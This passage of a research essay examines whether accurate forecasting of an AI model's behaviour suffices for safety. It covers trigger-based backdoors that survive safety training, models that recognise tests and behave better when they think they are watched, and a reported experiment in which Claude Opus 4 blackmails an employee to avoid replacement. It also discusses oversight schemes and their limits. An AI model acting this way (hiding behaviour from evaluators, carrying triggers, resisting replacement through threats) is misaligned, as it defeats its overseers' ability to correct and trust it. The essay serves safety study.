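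The experiment is most relevant to the assumption that the inputs stay the same. An observer who saw only prompts from 2023 could forecast the code perfectly and know nothing about what the model would write for prompts from 2024. Users in this example begin to send the trigger when the year changes, without looking for it. The safety training is relevant to the assumption of a fixed persona, because it changes the network. The outputs from before and after the training therefore come from different rules, and a clean record afterward may mean only that the trigger has become narrower.

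In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found the same division in a model's general behavior. They trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, then asked them questions unrelated to code. Misaligned answers, such as those expressing a wish to harm people, were common with the trigger but made up fewer than one in a thousand without it.

These results only partly support the argument from coherence. The models were coherent across topics, since bad behaviour in code went with bad behaviour in conversation, but their behaviour changed when the trigger was present. An observer who saw good conduct on many subjects and inferred good conduct everywhere would have been wrong about inputs containing the trigger.

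In both studies the researchers planted the trigger deliberately, so the results show that such personas are possible and can survive safety training, but not how often ordinary training produces them. A commenter on Nardo's essay suggested how one might arise by accident. Suppose good behaviour depends on some internal quantity that is always positive during training. Training would then never correct the model's behaviour when the quantity is negative. The commenter had found that a simple agent trained to balance a pole became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its usual value. Another reader replied that a model that merely breaks down on a strange input is less worrying than one that competently does harm.

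A model could also treat signs of a test as a trigger without anyone planning it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real conversations. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

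Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes the model's behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, report causal evidence that it sometimes does. The models they studied took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were unaware.

A model can behave very differently when it says it is in a test than when it says the situation is real. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced, and told it to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the employee in 6.5% of the cases where it said this was a test, and in 55.1% of the cases where it said the situation was real. A model's stated beliefs may not drive its behaviour, so this comparison is weaker evidence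 than a controlled experiment. The scenario was also artificial and left the model few other options.

The persona doesn't have to change between testing and use for any of this to happen, since the same rule can determine its behavior in both. A model that acts differently in use must be responding to a difference in its inputs, so the assumption of unchanged inputs fails again.

The size of the error depends on how many tests the model recognises. Suppose, for illustration, that the two blackmail rates hold generally and that the model takes nine tests in ten for tests. The observed rate would then be

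$$0.9\times6.5\%+0.1\times55.1\%\approx11\%$$

An observer could use this figure to forecast the results of further tests very accurately, but it would be only a fifth of the rate in situations that the model believed to be real.

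## When is accurate forecasting enough for safety?

In the blackmail example, an observer could forecast test results accurately and still be badly wrong about ordinary use. Suppose now that the forecasts are accurate on the inputs that users actually send. Let $H$ be a harmful event that would show up in the sequence of inputs and outputs, such as "the next reply contains a recipe for poison". The error in the forecast of $H$ can't exceed the total variation distance:

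$$\bigl|P(H\mid h)-M(H\mid h)\bigr|\le d_n$$

If $H$ concerns only the next reply, we can use the one-step distance instead. For example, if the observer forecasts harm with probability 0.002 and that distance is 0.001, the true probability is at most 0.003.

An accurate forecast of harm isn't necessarily low. If a persona gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, the observer's forecast converges to 1%. A service that sends 10,000 replies a day will produce about 100 harmful ones, as the observer expects. The forecast makes the service safer only if someone acts on it, for example by checking replies before they go out or shutting the service down.

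The harm must also appear in the record. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, the patient's illness may never enter the transcript. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with two hypotheses about a warning signal. Under one, the signal comes on when harm has occurred, and under the other, when someone has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both hypotheses fit equally well and their relative weights never change. If the recording fails, the evidence favours the second hypothesis, because the signal follows the record. An observer could then become very good at forecasting reports of harm while real harm went unreported.

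### Conditions for leaving the persona unidentified

An overseer can do without knowing the persona if five conditions hold. Each of them can fail on its own.

The prior must give the true persona appreciable weight. Bengio and colleagues consider a fair coin and an observer who allows for only two biased ones. Suppose these land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.1, and the observer initially gives them equal weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so the forecast depends only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. When heads are two ahead, the observer forecasts heads with probability 0.89, and when they are two behind, with probability 0.11. In a series of fair tosses the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the forecasts swing back and forth forever. If heads stood for a harmful reply, the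 overseer would alternate between alarm and relief while the true risk stayed at 1/2. With any positive weight on the fair coin, the forecasts would eventually settle near 1/2, but if that weight were tiny, the service might end before they did.

Accurate forecasting is enough only if the inputs after deployment come from the same process as those the observer watched. Suppose a bank tests a chatbot on questions from its staff, 0.1% of which are attempts to trick it, and then opens it to customers, who try to trick it in 10% of their questions. Such attempts are now a hundred times as common, so an average forecast error of 0.001 could grow to almost 0.1 if nearly all of the error comes from them.

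For accurate forecasting to be enough, the safety decision must depend only on forecasts that have converged. After a thousand harmless replies, an observer with a uniform prior over the rate of harmful ones can decide well whether to allow one more reply. But this observer still assigns a probability of 0.999 to at least one harmful reply in the next million, even if the persona never produces one, and so can't yet judge whether to approve a million replies in advance.

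The forecasts must also become accurate before the first irreversible harm. If the persona produces a thousand safe outputs and then fails, the forecasts become accurate only after the failure. The company can apologise for a rude reply and still benefit from the accurate forecasts that follow, but those forecasts can't restore a hospital's records if the model has deleted the only copy.

Finally, accurate forecasting is enough only if acting on a forecast does not change the inputs. Users whose requests the overseer blocks may rephrase them in ways that nobody has tried before. Even announcing a forecast can make it wrong. For example, no harm rate that a company announces can be correct if announcing a rate below 5% attracts bolder users, who push the actual rate to 7%, while announcing 5% or more scares them away and lowers the actual rate to 1%.

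Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, handle this by forecasting what would happen after each possible announcement. If several announcements would be correct, a separate program chooses among them by explicit criteria. If none would, the program can pick one with roughly the smallest error. In the example, that announcement is just under 5% and is off by about two percentage points. But it leads to seven times as much harm as announcing 5%, so the choice also needs a safety check.

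### Two decisions about the same model

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and can pay someone to check any reply before releasing it. A check costs 1 and always catches a harmful reply, while a harmful reply that gets through costs 200. The company should check a reply whenever the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1/200.

Let $p$ be the true probability and $m$ the forecast. The company makes the wrong choice only if 1/200 lies between them, and its expected loss is then

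$$|200p-1|\le 200\,|p-m|$$

A forecast error of 0.001 therefore causes a loss of at most 0.2 per reply, and the loss goes to zero as the forecasts converge. If the service and its users stay the same, the company eventually chooses almost as well as someone who knows the persona.

Now the company considers letting the same model make payments and run code on its servers. The inputs will include account balances, error messages and the results of earlier commands, none of which appear in the record. Suppose two personas remain, G and T. They behave identically in conversation, but G would use the tools responsibly and T would abuse them. If granting access gains 1 under G and loses 50 under T, it is worthwhile only if T's weight is below 1/51, or about 2%.

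An observer who gives T a weight of 1% will grant access, and one who gives T a weight of 10% will refuse, even though both forecast every chat reply equally well. The record of accurate forecasts justifies the company's decisions about checking replies, but it isn't enough to decide whether to grant the new permissions.

The company still doesn't need to identify the persona completely. If the remaining candidates differ only in their sense of humour, the decision about payments is the same for all of them. This suggests that the company can act safely without identifying the persona if it proceeds only when the same action is right for every plausible candidate.

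### Asking for help when candidates disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this idea to a program that gradually takes over a person's work. The program has a list of candidate rules for how the person, called the demonstrator, acts. The program treats a candidate as plausible if its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of all candidates at least as likely as itself.

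For each action, the program finds the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the program uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator to choose. It therefore asks with probability

$$q=1-\sum_a\min_{k\text{ plausible}}p_k(a\mid h)$$

If L and W are both plausible, the lowest probabilities are 1/2 for A and 0 for B. The program outputs A half the time and asks the demonstrator the other half. It learns only from the demonstrator's choices. If the demonstrator is L and $\alpha=0.01$, seven demonstrated A's reduce W's weight to 1/129. W is then no longer plausible, and the program stops asking.

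As long as the true rule remains plausible, the program never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The program also sometimes asks the demonstrator to choose, which can raise the total probability of an action to at most $1+q$ times the demonstrator's probability. For example, if the demonstrator is W, the probability of A rises from 1/2 to 3/4. An action that the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero.

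Cohen and colleagues prove that the true rule, with prior weight $w$, stays plausible forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. They also limit the requests:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t q_t^3\Bigr]\le |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w}+12\Bigr)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. If $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, the true rule stays plausible with probability at least 99%. But with two actions, the limit on the sum is about $5\times10^{15}$. Requests must eventually become rare, but the theorem gives no useful idea of when.

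In practice, the program can do much better than the theoretical limit. In a toy experiment, it imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The program considered about half a million candidate rules. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, most of them without a client request. The program asked the agent for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If the candidates started with equal weights, the theoretical limit for this experiment would be above $10^{50}$.

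Another theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of any bad event. The limit is lower for events that would be less likely if the demonstrator took every action, but it falls slowly. For extremely rare events, squaring the probability under the demonstrator divides the limit only by about eight. These results require the demonstrator's true rule to be on the list and $\alpha$ to be well below that rule's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues concede that the first requirement is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice on choosing $\alpha$. The demonstrator must also be safe to imitate and must answer in time.

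*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a program that has no list of candidates and can learn which actions are safe only by asking a mentor. In the worst case, if the program asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. In the proof, the inputs fall into many small regions, and knowing the right action in one region doesn't help in the others. The program therefore has to guess in regions where it hasn't asked. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the risks accumulate over a long deployment.

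The program can do better if the mentor's rule comes from a sufficiently simple class and what is safe for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. It can then ask the mentor whenever an input differs too much from those it has already asked about. If $n$ numbers describe an input, the extra risk over $T$ steps shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of requests grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps with $n=1$ give an extra risk of 0.01 and 100,000 requests. With $n=10$, the extra risk is 0.52 and the number of requests is about 720,000. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so these bounds help only if a far shorter description captures what matters for safety.

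*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same rule of acting alone in familiar situations and asking for help in unfamiliar ones. It points out that the total risk goes to zero as the planned deployment gets longer, not as a given deployment goes on. The designer must therefore set the program's level of caution based on the planned length.

### The worst plausible persona

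The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues uses the same kind of plausible set to decide whether to block an action. Its method relies on the true persona's weight being unlikely to fall far. If the true persona produces the text, one divided by its posterior weight does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this quantity ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. So if the true persona starts with weight $w$, its weight never falls below $\delta w$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whether or not the observer ever identifies it.

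The mixture forecast of harm is then at least $\delta w$ times the true probability, which gives

$$P(H\mid h,x)\le\frac{M(H\mid h,x)}{\delta w}$$

With $w=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the true risk is at most 2,000 times the forecast. To keep the true risk below 1%, an overseer would have to block anything with a forecast above one in 200,000.

Bengio and colleagues get a more useful bound from the set of plausible personas. If $\alpha<\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true persona is always in this set, and

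$$P(H\mid h,x)\le\max_{k\text{ plausible}}p_k(H\mid h,x)$$

They compare this to a committee whose members have different theories that all fit the data. The majority may be wrong, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is always at least as high as that of the member who is right.

Unlike merging, this bound holds for every input, including inputs that never occurred. In the decision about payments, a T with 10% of the weight counts as plausible for any $\alpha$ up to 0.1. The mixture forecast of abuse is 10%, but the bound is 100%, so the company would refuse. The observer must still know what each candidate persona would do with the tools, and the true persona must be among the candidates.

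The drawback is too much caution. In the earlier list of personas that each fail after a different number of safe outputs, the overseer needs $\alpha$ below about $2.5\times10^{-8}$ to cover, with 95% confidence, the persona that fails after a thousand. With $\alpha$ that small, some plausible persona would be about to fail at each of the first 6,300 steps or so, and the overseer would block all of those outputs. This would prevent the failure, but it would also block the thousand safe outputs before it. If L were the true persona, all 6,300 blocks would be false alarms. And if nobody saw what the blocked outputs would have been, the overseer would learn nothing and keep blocking forever.

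Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on an agent choosing among ten actions with random rewards. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the run, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. The agent didn't know which of 1,024 reward rules was true. With $\alpha$ near zero, the rule blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. Explosions were frequent when $\alpha$ was near one, because the rule blocked little. At intermediate values, it performed much like a rule based on the ordinary mixture forecast, and sometimes did worse on both reward and explosions. The theorem's protection thus comes from a small $\alpha$, which makes the agent much less useful.

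*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this caution to the meaning of "harm". The proposed system would raise a warning if an action is harmful under any plausible interpretation of the safety instructions. It could also reject questions whose premise is extremely improbable, since conditional forecasts are undefined when the premise has probability zero.

All these methods require posterior weights that nobody can calculate exactly for a realistic list. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the posterior and using its forecasts to block harmful actions. The danger is that the network might systematically underestimate harm. They prove a bound of the form

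$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\,R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and $C$ is the factor by which training can increase that share. If $R$ is one in a million and $C$ is 10, the probability is at most one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues argue, without measuring either number, that both should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates and the training never rewards a forecast for its consequences.

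Even if the numbers are small, the guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the truth. In the payments example, a predictor that assigns a 10% chance to abuse is honest and accurate relative to the posterior, even if the persona is T. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the danger.

### Can a mimic surprise its user?

*When can a mimic surprise you?* (Johnston, 2022) gives a more optimistic argument from merging. A mimic is a program that learns to predict a sequence of texts, then generates new ones by sampling from its predictions. Suppose a user learns to forecast the same texts, and the user and the mimic initially agree on which events are possible. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, each should expect their forecasts to merge. Since the mimic samples from its own forecast, the user can then predict what it will write by predicting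 an ordinary text.

A user may be able to predict coarse features of the mimic's texts without being able to write such texts. A user who knows how often fantasy novels are enjoyable might predict how enjoyable the mimic's fantasy novels will be. Johnston shows that predicting coarse features in this way works if, for example, the order of the texts doesn't affect their probability.

It can also survive some further training. Suppose developers reward the mimic for a feature of the text and penalise it for departing from its original distribution $q_0$. The new distribution $q$ maximises

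$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reward $r$ is zero for texts with the feature and minus infinity for the rest, the mimic produces only texts with the feature, in their original proportions. If most cheerful books are about friendship, most of the mimic's cheerful books will be too.

The result changes if the reward depends on something in the world that the text only partly controls. In Johnston's example, developers reward books that persuade a random reader. Any book that might fail to persuade has an expected reward of minus infinity, so only books certain to persuade remain, and they all argue that the sky is blue. If such books accounted for 1% of successful persuasion before, they now account for all of it. Johnston suggests using this original share to estimate how badly an objective will go wrong. With weaker rewards,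 the change is less extreme but still hard to forecast.

A commenter objected that long texts never repeat, so if the user and the mimic record every detail, they have only a list of the books they have read. The commenter argued that they must decide which details to ignore before they can learn anything general. Johnston replied that he didn't know how convergence would play out in practice, but that the theorem doesn't depend on long-run frequencies. The reply is correct, because each text can favour some hypotheses over others, and so two forecasters can merge even if no text ever occurs twice. But the objection does show that the argument requires a lot of the two priors, which must connect old texts to new ones and agree about which events are possible. Johnston gave his main claim a 45% chance of being roughly true.

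His 2023 follow-up, *Opinion merging for AI control*, tries to simplify the problem by tracking just two features of a text: whether it seems true to the user and whether it is true. A prior can easily cover every combination of these features, but the user must learn the combinations from suitable texts. If the user misjudges 1% of true texts and 1% of false ones, and half of all texts are true, then 99% of the texts that seem true are true. If a generator produces true texts only 1% of the time and the user's error rates stay the same, only half of the texts that seem true are true.

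Johnston also warns that forecasts of different features may converge at different speeds. A user could become very good at forecasting whether a mimic's answers are useful long before they can forecast whether the answers are safe.

### When knowing the persona is not enough

Developers who have a network's parameters already know its persona in the formal sense, since they can calculate the probability of any output for any input they choose. But they can't do this for every input users might send, so they may not know whether a trigger exists.

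Even perfect knowledge of the risks doesn't help an overseer who accepts too many of them. In the experiment with explosions, Bengio and colleagues included a rule that used the true probabilities and blocked actions with more than a 10% risk. Many runs still ended in an explosion. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk, the probability of at least one explosion is

$$1-0.9^{25}\approx93\%$$

To keep the total below 1%, each action would need a risk of at most about 0.04%.

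Knowing what a model will write also doesn't tell us what the text will cause. An engineer might know what code a model will produce and still miss the flaw in it. Johnston's follow-up assumes that a text has the same consequences whoever writes it. This assumption fails if the model runs experiments to produce the text. Everyday experience may also mislead us. People who want an AI to make them rich may think of the rich people they know, but the AI could use methods none of them used.

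Harm can also depend on how people use a predictor and what other programs it interacts with. The 2026 guarantee from Bengio and colleagues does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, and it applies to only one predictor at a time. A program that always sets its price 1% above its rival's does little damage if the rival's price is fixed, but two such programs taking turns raise the price to 2.7 times its starting level after a hundred moves.
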